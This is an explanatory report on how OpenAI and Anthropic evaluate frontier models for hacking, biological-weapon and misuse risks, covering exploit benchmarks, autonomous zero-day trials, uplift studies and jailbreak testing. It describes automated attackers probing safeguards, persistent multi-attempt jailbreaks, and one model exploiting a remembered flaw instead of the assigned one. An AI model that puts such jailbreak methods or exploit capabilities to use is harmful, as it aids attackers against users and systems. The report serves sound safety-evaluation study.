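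Suppose a model fully exploits 30 of 41 flaws, completes 8 of the 16 steps on another 8, and completes 4 of the 16 on the last 3. The fully exploited flaws earn 30 points, the next group earns 8 × 8/16 = 4, and the last group earns 3 × 4/16 = 0.75. The total is 34.75 out of 41, or 84.8%.

An all-or-nothing rule would give the same model 30 out of 41, or 73.2%. The difference is entirely partial credit for flaws the model never exploited. Partial credit helps developers who want early warning, because it shows progress before the first complete success. But it can also make a score look more alarming than it is. A model that reached 13 or 14 steps on every flaw would score about 84% without producing a finished exploit.

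Taking the best of five attempts also raises the score. A model that succeeded on every flaw exactly once in five attempts would score 100%, even though four-fifths of its attempts failed. This scoring fairly measures the danger from an attacker who can practise in private at little cost, but it would overstate the danger from one who gets a single chance.

Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. A model can only reach 100% by completing an exploit for all 41 flaws, whereas Sol's 78.5% could come from different mixes of full and partial credit. OpenAI had slightly changed the scoring and its testing set-up since Sol's card, which raised scores a little, so figures from the two cards are not quite comparable.

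ExploitBench also targets only V8, which is one component of Chrome. It keeps the defences of an ordinary V8 release where it can, but an attacker who has beaten V8 still faces the browser defences around it.

### Skill or memory?

All 41 flaws in ExploitBench are public, and there is plenty of discussion of similar flaws online. OpenAI therefore warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's perfect score. In OpenAI's example, Astra received the description and patch for a 2023 flaw but failed to build a working exploit from them. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used that one to take control of the program.

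How much this matters depends on what the score is for. A model that remembers old flaws can help an attacker whose target has not installed old patches, so the ability is sometimes dangerous. But Critical is mostly about unknown flaws in well-defended systems, which a model cannot have memorized. The run in OpenAI's example is evidence that the model remembers known flaws, so it does not show whether the model can find unknown ones.

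OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports in the card that Astra achieved full code execution on these flaws much more often than Sol while writing far less text. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, gives Astra's score on this version as 39.0%.

A perfect score on old flaws does not predict a perfect score on new ones, but the 61-point drop does not establish that the model solved the old flaws from memory. The newer flaws may be harder, because browser makers keep strengthening their defences. A success rate averaged over attempts would also be lower than a best-of-five score, even on identical flaws. Partial credit can't explain the drop, since at 100% every old flaw had also ended in a full exploit.

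During the test on the newer set, Astra also found two zero-days and used them as parts of its exploits. Nobody had planted these flaws or knew about them, so Astra could not have remembered them. OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers.

Using recent flaws solves the problem only for a while, because write-ups of the summer's flaws will end up in the training data of later models, so OpenAI will have to keep rebuilding the set. Each new version will differ in difficulty from the last, which makes it difficult for a developer to keep a test both fresh and stable.

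### ExploitGym and SRE-Bench

ExploitGym is much larger and gives no partial credit. Of its 869 challenges, 502 involve flaws in ordinary applications and code libraries, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it must run unauthorised code on a separate target and retrieve a secret that the system generates afresh each time. A second AI agent then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

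That last check makes ExploitGym stricter than ExploitBench. A model that broke in through a different flaw it recalled, as Astra did in OpenAI's example, would get no credit. A real attacker would not care which flaw worked, so ExploitGym understates what a model can do in this respect, but it better measures whether the model can exploit the particular flaw it was given.

Astra's 42.4%, which OpenAI published with its launch announcement, is roughly 370 complete exploits out of 869, compared with about 260 for Sol. OpenAI set no time limit but capped how much text the models could produce, and plotted success against the amount of text. This plot is more informative than a single percentage because a model that thinks for longer generally solves more. Astra's lead was clearest at lower text limits. OpenAI also kept the test environment offline, partly to stop models from finding shortcuts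 to the secret.

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what compiled software does, a skill that supports hacking. Companies usually distribute software in compiled form, which computers can run but people can barely read. Attackers need this skill to study that software, and defenders need it to analyze malicious software they have caught. The benchmark uses 262 versions of 19 privately written programs, compiled in different ways and with different kinds of protection. A model passes a version only if it meets all six objectives.

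Within four tries, Astra solved 260 of the 262 versions (99.2%), using about a quarter as much text as Sol. The original programs were never public, so contamination is unlikely to explain the result. The versions are not separate problems, though, because a model that can solve one version of a program is more likely to solve the others. This was the test's first appearance in an OpenAI card. It was still informative for the model before Astra, but Astra's score leaves almost no room to measure improvement in its successors.

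### Hours alone with a browser

Every benchmark so far starts from a flaw or a program that someone has chosen. To test whether Astra could work without that starting point, OpenAI's security experts supervised several long trials on widely used software. The card describes two, one against a browser and one against an operating system kernel. OpenAI has not named either product, because some systems may remain unpatched.

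Astra received a goal, the source code, working copies of the software and a few common research tools. It also had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, at the highest reasoning setting. The experts could monitor the test for safety and confirm results, but they could not offer knowledge or ideas, or influence what Astra looked at.

These rules are much stricter than normal practice. When security researchers work with an AI agent, they usually choose which part of the program to examine, share what they already know and stop the agent when it reaches a dead end. Success under those conditions depends as much on the researcher as on the model, and OpenAI wanted to measure the model's contribution alone.

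In the browser trial, Astra took 29 hours to find several zero-days and combine them into an attack that ran its own code outside the barrier that normally confines web pages. The experts then realised that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the official release, and asked it to adapt the attack to that version. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating-system trial, Astra again found several zero-days and within 12 hours had an exploit that turned limited access to a machine into much greater control over it.

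The experts kept to the rules when they made their request in the middle of the browser trial, because they gave Astra no technical help. But Astra relied on people to notice that its first success did not count and to set the next task. An attacker without such a supervisor might have discovered the problem only when the exploit failed on a victim's computer. I would call this a small amount of human help, far less than guiding each step.

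OpenAI also does not give the number of attempts or describe any failed trials, so readers cannot work out a success rate. They can still rely on the reported successes. The experts checked them, and OpenAI sent the flaws to the maintainers, who would soon notice if the flaws were not real.

### Did Astra meet the threshold?

The cyber section of OpenAI's card does not specify which of the two conditions the Critical verdict is based on, but the card's opening summary describes Astra in terms very close to the zero-day condition. The browser and operating-system trials are the best evidence that Astra meets that condition, and the two zero-days in the newer ExploitBench set also support this.

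Two detailed successes don't amount to "many". According to the same card, the outside lab Irregular saw Astra break into real products but never into a fully hardened target. Part of the disagreement may be over what "hardened" means. The evidence for the whole-attack condition was thinner in September, and some of the most striking results came later. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra and its successor got through a simulated company network with no planted way in.

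A strict reader could therefore argue that OpenAI applied the Critical label slightly early. That is better than applying it late, because a late rating would leave a dangerous model with too few safeguards, while an early one requires the company to add some extra ones.

### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic also uses ExploitBench and ExploitGym, along with two tests of its own. One is based on Firefox 147 and the other on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source software. The Firefox results show most clearly how finding a flaw differs from exploiting it. In that test, each model had 250 trials and received partial credit for incomplete exploits.

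Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 trials (98.0%), Mythos 5 in 221 (88.4%) and Opus 5 in 131 (52.4%). Opus 5 earned at least half marks in 87.2% of trials, close to Mythos 5's 90.0%. Opus 5 earned at least half marks without producing a full exploit in 87 trials, while Mythos 5 did so in only 4. A report that gave just one of these measures would have made Opus 5 and Mythos 5 look either nearly equal or very different.

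Results on the OSS-Fuzz test, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws with little human steering, show the same pattern. When Opus 5 came out, SecurityWeek reported that it came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but fell well short at exploiting them. Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate, because it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. If so, a developer has some control over how dangerous a capable model becomes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that choice, though, because Opus 5 is also cheaper and differs from Mythos 5 in other ways.

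These results are hard to compare with OpenAI's, even on shared benchmarks, because the test conditions differ. In an earlier round of ExploitBench, Anthropic gave each model three trials per flaw, while OpenAI later gave five. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once 66% of the time with three attempts and 83% of the time with five, so it would look much stronger under OpenAI's rules. Anthropic also sent its results and full transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. Other developers could take the same precaution.

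On ExploitGym, Anthropic stops its models after two hours or six hours, while OpenAI limits the amount of text but not the time. Anthropic also has each model judge whether its own exploits used the intended flaw. The benchmark's designers checked this kind of judging against the decisions of human experts, but it is still odd for a model to mark its own work, and a more capable model might judge more accurately or more leniently. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley led the work on ExploitGym, with collaborators that included Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so the latter two helped to build a test that they now use on their own models.

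Readers can't use the companies' risk ratings to rank the models either, because each company wrote its own definitions. Astra is at the top of OpenAI's scale, and Mythos 5.1 is in the lower of Anthropic's two cyber tiers.

### The November models

By November, OpenAI had rated more than one model Critical. On November 5, the company announced a specialist version of Astra for approved security teams. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym and received a Critical rating, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). In a separate exercise, it reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same tools.

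These are OpenAI's own figures, but one result had an outside check. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla has no reason to invent bugs in its own product. Counts of confirmed new flaws also avoid contamination, because the model can't have learned unknown flaws from its training data. But these counts don't account for search effort, so 81 flaws could reflect either a very capable model or a very long search.

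On November 17, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both models meet the Critical threshold, and OpenAI calls them its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks. The commentator Mowshowitz quotes the passages on both points in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The card separates the tests that informed the Critical assessment from those that OpenAI includes only as further information. This is an improvement on the September card, where readers had to guess how much each test counted.

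At least four OpenAI models had therefore reached Critical within eleven weeks. The framework has no higher level, so the rating, much like a saturated benchmark, can show that the next model is also dangerous but not how much more dangerous it is than Astra.

Anthropic updated its own pair on November 9. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. In September, cyber access to Mythos was still to come. Organisations doing defensive security work can now apply for it, so tests with the safeguards off have become more relevant.

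### From a score to a real attack

An exploit is only one part of an attack. In nearly all these tests, someone else has chosen the target, set it up and handed over the source code. A real attacker has to find an organisation that runs the vulnerable software and has something worth taking, and often can't see the source code.

Exploits also differ in the access they require. A browser exploit works only if somebody opens the hostile page, and the operating-system exploit in OpenAI's trial works only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. Small differences between targets matter too. In the browser trial, Astra needed 12 more hours to move from one version of a browser to another.

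The benchmarks tell us least about whether a model can avoid detection. A model isn't penalized for crashing a test program several hundred times before it succeeds, but the same crashes on a company's servers might alert the security team. Astra does seem weaker at evading detection than at exploiting flaws, averaging 52% on the first and 100% on the second in one set of Irregular's tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that even the AI Security Institute's simulated network had no security team watching it.

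The scores are still not reassuring, because a criminal group that already knows how to choose victims, get a foothold and stay hidden may lack only the exploit, and these models have become good at developing exploits. Many organisations also run software that is older and less well defended than anything in OpenAI's expert trials. An attacker would not need a zero-day to break into these systems, and would benefit from the models' recall of old flaws, which undermines ExploitBench as a test.

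OpenAI analyses the danger from Astra by asking whether the model reduces the skill, time, cost or effort needed to find flaws, build reliable exploits, link the steps together and keep an intrusion going. Its benchmarks give good evidence about finding flaws and building exploits, much less about linking the steps, and almost none about keeping an intrusion going while someone is trying to stop it.

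## How do developers test whether a model could help make biological or chemical weapons?

A hacking test can end in a working exploit because a closed computer system contains the damage. Nobody can safely or legally run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so developers test skills that a weapon-maker would need and that ordinary scientists use every day, such as working out why an experiment failed, predicting how a protein will behave or planning a long project. They infer the danger from how well the model does on these tests.

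That inference depends on a theory about what stops people now. OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main obstacles for novices is learning practical laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and seldom write down. If so, a model that can explain a failed experiment removes part of the obstacle, but the same score means much less if novices mostly fail for other reasons, such as poor dexterity or missing materials.

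Most questions in these stand-in tests also cover a single step, whereas in a real project early errors spoil later work. Test writers often leave out the most dangerous subjects on purpose. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind a widely used virology test, excludes overtly hazardous material from it, which makes the test safer to handle but less representative of the real threat.

### Helping a novice or helping an expert

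OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish two levels of help, the lower of which concerns novices and weapons that already exist. OpenAI's framework calls this level High, and a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. Anthropic calls its equivalent CB-1, for "chemical and biological", and defines it as significant help for people with basic technical training.

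The upper level concerns new weapons. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that completes the whole engineering cycle without human involvement. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to manage everything from design to deployment without one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 but not CB-2.

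Around the time it released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Anthropic made its CB-2 threshold harder to reach by narrowing the wording from significantly helping threat actors to replacing scarce expertise. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls this a weakening of the policy. He argues that needing top specialists is only one of many barriers, and that a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists.

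The new definition probably mattered within weeks. In its June card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that its decision on CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models. That description comes close to meeting the old definition. Anthropic still widened its biological safeguards for Mythos 5, so the change had less practical effect than the label suggests.

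### Four sets of questions

OpenAI tests for the High level with four sets of questions about laboratory work. Each set has a threshold based on how human experts performed, and a model that exceeds it counts as showing the ability.

| Question set | Questions | Expert mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
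| Published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Each question in the virology set describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones, so a random guess succeeds at most about one time in 16. The 36 virologists who tried the test averaged 22.1%. Anthropic uses that average as its mark, while OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, so a model that scored 25% would exceed Anthropic's mark but not OpenAI's. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, above both marks, so the choice between them no longer matters much.

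The protocol questions describe a procedure with a serious mistake and the poor result that followed, and the model must identify what to fix. OpenAI changed them from multiple choice to short answer, which makes guessing harder. Nineteen scientists with PhDs set the baseline. This is the only set of questions on which Astra scored below that baseline even when its refusals were counted as correct.

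For the 156-question set, scientists wrote out 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that are not available online, then wrote three questions about each. Astra did better on these than on well-known published protocols, whereas it would be expected to do worse if it were mainly repeating memorised text. The expert mark is unreliable, though, because it is the 80th percentile of 12 people and so depends on the scores of two or three of them.

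OpenAI calculated the 80% mark on the tacit-knowledge set differently, by scoring the experts' most common answer to each question as if one person had given them all. This cancels out many individual mistakes, so the mark is probably higher than a typical expert would reach alone.

Some earlier reports gave less detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports from spring 2025 against a list of criteria for describing such tests. For any single test, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 criteria, and Anthropic's report on Opus 4 no more than 11 of 23.

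### When a refusal counts as a right answer

Astra's training makes it refuse some of these questions, which lowers its raw score. OpenAI therefore publishes a second score that counts every refusal as correct, including partial answers in which the model withholds information for safety reasons.

On the 60-question set, whether Astra reaches the expert mark of 80%, or 48 questions, depends on how refusals are counted. Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63.33%), ten short of the mark. Counting its 16 refusals as successes raises the total to 54 (90%), six above the mark.

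The adjusted score is an upper bound because it counts every refused question as correct, and Astra would probably have gotten some of them wrong. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so blind guessing on the 16 refused questions would have added about four correct answers, for a total of 42, or 70%. To reach the mark, Astra would have needed to answer at least ten of the 16 correctly. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of the score. That would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, but it assumes that the refused questions were no harder than the rest.

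The bound applies only to this run of the test. It includes no credit for the six questions Astra answered wrongly, and Astra might have answered some of those correctly with better prompting.

Counting refusals as successes also means that a developer can raise the adjusted score by training a model to refuse more often. OpenAI says Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of these sets, and it attributes most of the large jumps in reported scores to safety training. Changes in the adjusted score are therefore poor evidence of growing ability. A helpful-only model would avoid much of the problem, and OpenAI uses one for its higher-level tests.

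Astra passes three of the four marks with the adjustment and two without it. OpenAI thinks two of the three sets Astra passed may be saturated and is considering retiring them. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as High, and it says further laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion.

Anthropic also relies on precaution at this level. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the company's threshold of 0.80. A third test, on DNA design, is harder to interpret. In the July card for Opus 5, a model had to get past every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens to be rated "high concern". By September, Anthropic required it to meet every criterion for all ten. The company plans to drop the test because its scoring can pass designs that would not work and reject some that would.

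### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to test whether a model helps novices is to give it to some of them and not to others. For years, few developers did this. In a July 2025 survey of seven companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. A trial like this measures planning but not the ability to carry out a plan.

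In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models helped novices do biology in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless one. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

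The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

However, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

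The models appear more helpful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. The models seem to have helped people start the work and make more progress, but not finish it.

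Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. People who used the models more did not do better, at least at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less useful, while the other group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

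Models already outscored experts on biology benchmarks when the trial began, so its results are a strong reason not to read a score like Astra's 55.78% as a measure of what a novice could do with the model. The results are weak evidence about the current danger, because GPT-5 reached participants only in the last weeks of the trial and today's models are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. A determined attacker might also have longer than eight weeks, though he would have to obtain the materials and laboratory equipment that the trial provided.

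### Predicting experiments

For the higher level, OpenAI tests whether a model can predict the results of real biological experiments, because good predictions would reduce the trial and error that takes up much of a scientist's time when designing something new. Most of the tests use unpublished data, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. The table gives Astra's better result where OpenAI tested both the ordinary and the helpful-only versions.

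| What the model predicts | OpenAI's threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a gene-therapy virus will assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well certain viral proteins work with animal cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How viruses that infect bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra did not reach any of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. In hacking, Astra was clearly ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but here it clearly improved only on the second test, where Sol had scored 0.30. Sol had scored 0.529 on the first test and 0.43 on the third.

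The thresholds are the weakest part of this argument. At the lower level, they are based on the scores of people who answered the same questions. For the last three tests in the table, which are new, OpenAI relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the evolution test. The survey can gather informed opinion, but nobody has measured how accurate a model's predictions must be before they would help an expert build a weapon, so the evidence doesn't support a threshold as precise as 0.60.

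OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary for much the same reason. It says they are difficult to set, it is still working with specialists on how to interpret the tests, and it expects to change both the methods and the thresholds. It has already retired two older tests. It dropped one partly because a label in the test files revealed how many answers were right. The other used an AI model's predictions to score DNA designs, so the tested model might have done well by copying the scoring model's mistakes.

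OpenAI and Anthropic judge similar tests by very different thresholds. Both use a test of virus shells from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic counts a result as notable if its model, using only its own knowledge, beats a standard AI tool for proteins. In OpenAI's version, that tool scores 0.288, far below both Astra's 0.528 and the threshold of 0.600. The same kind of result can therefore look alarming in Anthropic's report and reassuring in OpenAI's, although the two versions are not equivalent because OpenAI gives the model 5,000 solved examples to learn from.

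Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's test of virus shells. On a test in designing RNA, a molecule related to DNA, it scored above the 75th percentile of 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Anthropic still placed it below CB-2 because it considers these tests "necessary but insufficient": a model that fails them probably can't do the larger job, but one that passes may still lack something else the job requires. Such tests are most useful while models fail them, as Astra failed OpenAI's. Once a model passes, the developer needs another kind of evidence, and Anthropic uses expert judgement.

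### Asking the experts

Anthropic's specialists in biology and chemistry rate the model's help from 0 to 4. A 0 means it added nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 3 means it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it gave rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

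When three people differ that much, adding or removing one could change the overall result. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises Anthropic for relying heavily on subjective grades from possibly fewer than ten experts. It also argues that the RNA test may have understated the model's ability, since the human participants had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources.

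The experts' comments were more informative than their ratings. Besides the lack of original ideas, they noticed that Mythos 5.1 summarised research well but made optimistic plans, which it revised only when someone challenged it. Some of its figures turned out to be guesses. People who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of these errors, so they got more reliable help from it than people who knew less and needed more help.

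Anthropic also runs exercises in which teams have 16 hours to solve a hard problem with the model. The September exercise set a defensive task, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Five biologists, two of them experts on plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using AI models. Graders could not reliably tell which teams had a plant disease expert, and the best team without one outscored an expert team on every measure. This result is directly relevant to CB-2, which is about replacing scarce expertise, but five teams are too few to settle the question.

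Anthropic ran a larger exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November, with one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. In the first scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier.

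But no report in these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model helped people produce ambitious plans very quickly, but the graders doubted the plans would work. The graders also estimated the time saved, rather than comparing it with teams working without the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

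### Would a gradual rise reveal a sudden danger?

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but worries about how anyone will notice when a later model reaches it. Scores rise slightly from one card to the next, and each time Anthropic decides that the rise is too small to reach the threshold. He expects a sudden jump at some point, perhaps because somebody finds a way around the models' usual failings, and doubts that these tests would catch it in advance. He also wants Anthropic to say what result would have crossed the threshold.

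Simple arithmetic supports part of his worry. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed, each with the same independent chance of success. At 70% per step, the whole project succeeds about 3% of the time. At 80%, it succeeds about 11% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 95% about 60%. Scores for single steps would improve steadily while the chance of finishing rose about twentyfold. Real projects are more complicated, because people can repeat a failed step and some steps are much harder than others, but steady gains on short tests can still hide a sharp increase in danger.

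There are two reasons to think testers would get some warning. First, they can measure progress along the whole chain. Hong and colleagues did this and found gains at nearly every step but none in completed projects. Feasibility ratings serve a similar purpose because graders assess the whole plan, and a jump from 3 to 7 would be hard to miss. Second, Anthropic looked for the kind of workaround Mowshowitz has in mind. It found that better prompting and tools somewhat reduced Mythos 5.1's failings, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort.

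These checks work only if developers run them often enough. In July, Anthropic used only automated tests on Opus 5, not expert panels or trials with people, because it judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on some of those tests, and Anthropic relied on other evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was still stronger. Skipping costly panels and trials is sensible for a model that seems no more capable, but developers then rely on automated tests to decide when the panels and trials are needed. Those tests are most likely to miss a change in capability when it is sudden.

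## How do developers test the safeguards against misuse?

Hacking and biology tests measure what a model can do, so developers use other tests to find out what a user can get it to do. A more capable model can be harder to misuse. Fable 5 was much better at hacking than the older Opus 4.8, but in Anthropic's launch tests in June 2026, an automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. The difference came from the protections around Fable 5, which don't remove the model's dangerous ability. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that he thinks of them as "speed bumps rather than barricades".

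### Which layers does a score cover?

Companies protect commercial models with measures including trained refusals, system prompts, classifiers and vetted access. They also monitor accounts, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

Most published misuse scores cover only the first layer, or the first two, because a strong filter could hide weaknesses in the model. These scores therefore do not show how well the finished product resists misuse. In its September card, Anthropic gives many results for Fable 5.1 both with and without its consumer app's system prompt.

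| Test of Fable 5.1 | No system prompt | Consumer app's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless single requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Child-safety conversations handled well | 84% | 100% |
| Election conversations handled well | 90% | 88% |

The model alone would mishandle about 53 out of 1,000 harmful requests, compared with about 5 when it has the app's instructions. The small drop on elections is within the margin of error. Neither column includes the production classifiers. The first column matters most to companies that build their own products on the model, because they have to write their own instructions. Anthropic encourages them to include safety rules.

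### Single requests and long conversations

In the simplest test, the developer sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts the safe answers. Anthropic counts an answer as safe if it does not help with the requested harm, and OpenAI checks answers and actions against its safety policies. Each company therefore grades its model against its own rules, and a high score cannot show that those rules are good.

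Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, the lowest of the five recent Claude models in the card, and Mythos 5 scored highest, at 97.09%. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where the strict grading described earlier had a large effect.

Long conversations are harder to handle because a user can reveal a harmful purpose gradually. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays the user. To test for influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens on social media, Anthropic uses a new set of 16 scenarios and runs ten conversations for each. The model fails if it gives partial help towards a harmful goal, even if it never completes the request.

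Fable 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 overall in these conversations, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts and found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. This distinction matters to anyone trying to fix the model, and a percentage would not have shown it.

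The results for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic published on September 22, were also mixed. The model was better than Opus 5 at handling conversations about biological weapons but worse at handling those about surveillance and influence operations.

The grading method depends on the test. When an automated attacker tries to make Fable complete a hacking task, a program checks whether the task succeeded. Anthropic grades conversations with a separate written rubric for each risk area, so scores of 90% on elections and 84% on child safety do not mean the model is safer on elections. OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and test sets change over time, which makes scores from different cards hard to compare.

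### Harmful jobs for agents

Anthropic tests its coding agent, Claude Code, on 61 malicious requests and 61 that are sensitive but permitted, such as testing a website for weaknesses. It runs each request ten times, without the extra safeguards used in production. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests (83.6%) and helped with more permitted ones (99.7%).

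Of the models in its card, Opus 5.5 helped with permitted security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. This suggests that part of Anthropic's gain in helpfulness came from the model complying more readily with requests in general. The classifiers should catch many of the malicious requests that the model accepts, but they have more of them to catch, and the model is less likely to refuse an attacker who gets past them.

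These percentages come from few distinct requests. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 differ by about 41 of 610 runs, a gap that four or five requests could produce if one model always refused them and the other always accepted them. The ranking also reversed on a different test, in which the models controlled a computer and received 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of these tasks and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%.

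The simulated influence campaigns mentioned earlier also involve an agent, which works for several simulated weeks on social media platforms that ban accounts and limit posting. In one scenario it tries to discourage voters, and in the other it tries to inflame social divisions. The model makes eight attempts at each of three difficulty levels, and the published score is the median at the hardest level. This score measures the ability of the helpful-only version rather than the safeguards. The maximum is 32, and Mythos 5.1 scored at least five points higher than Mythos 5 in both scenarios.

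### Withstanding every attempt

OpenAI runs two kinds of jailbreak test on Astra. The first uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts, written by other AI models, about biology, violence and hacking. Half come from an attacker model that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, to check whether Astra also resists unfamiliar attacks. In the second test, the attacker reads Astra's answers and changes its approach over several messages, because an attacker whose first request fails can try again.

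OpenAI scores the second test by the worst case, so the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's *n* attempts. A model that rarely fails on a single attempt can still be likely to fail against a persistent attacker. If a model fails 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of withstanding 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% would raise that chance to about 90%.

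Real attempts are not independent, so the simple formula can give an estimate that is too high or too low. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on later attempts, and a method that works once may work many times. Failures can also be concentrated in a few tasks. If a model always failed on one task in 100 and never on the others, its average failure rate would be 1%, but it would withstand 100 attempts on 99% of the tasks. Outside a test, the company may notice the repeated attempts and suspend the account.

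Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models on both tests. OpenAI calls the second result promising evidence that Astra's resistance carries over to new attacks, because the attackers differed considerably from those used in training.

### Instructions hidden in web pages and files

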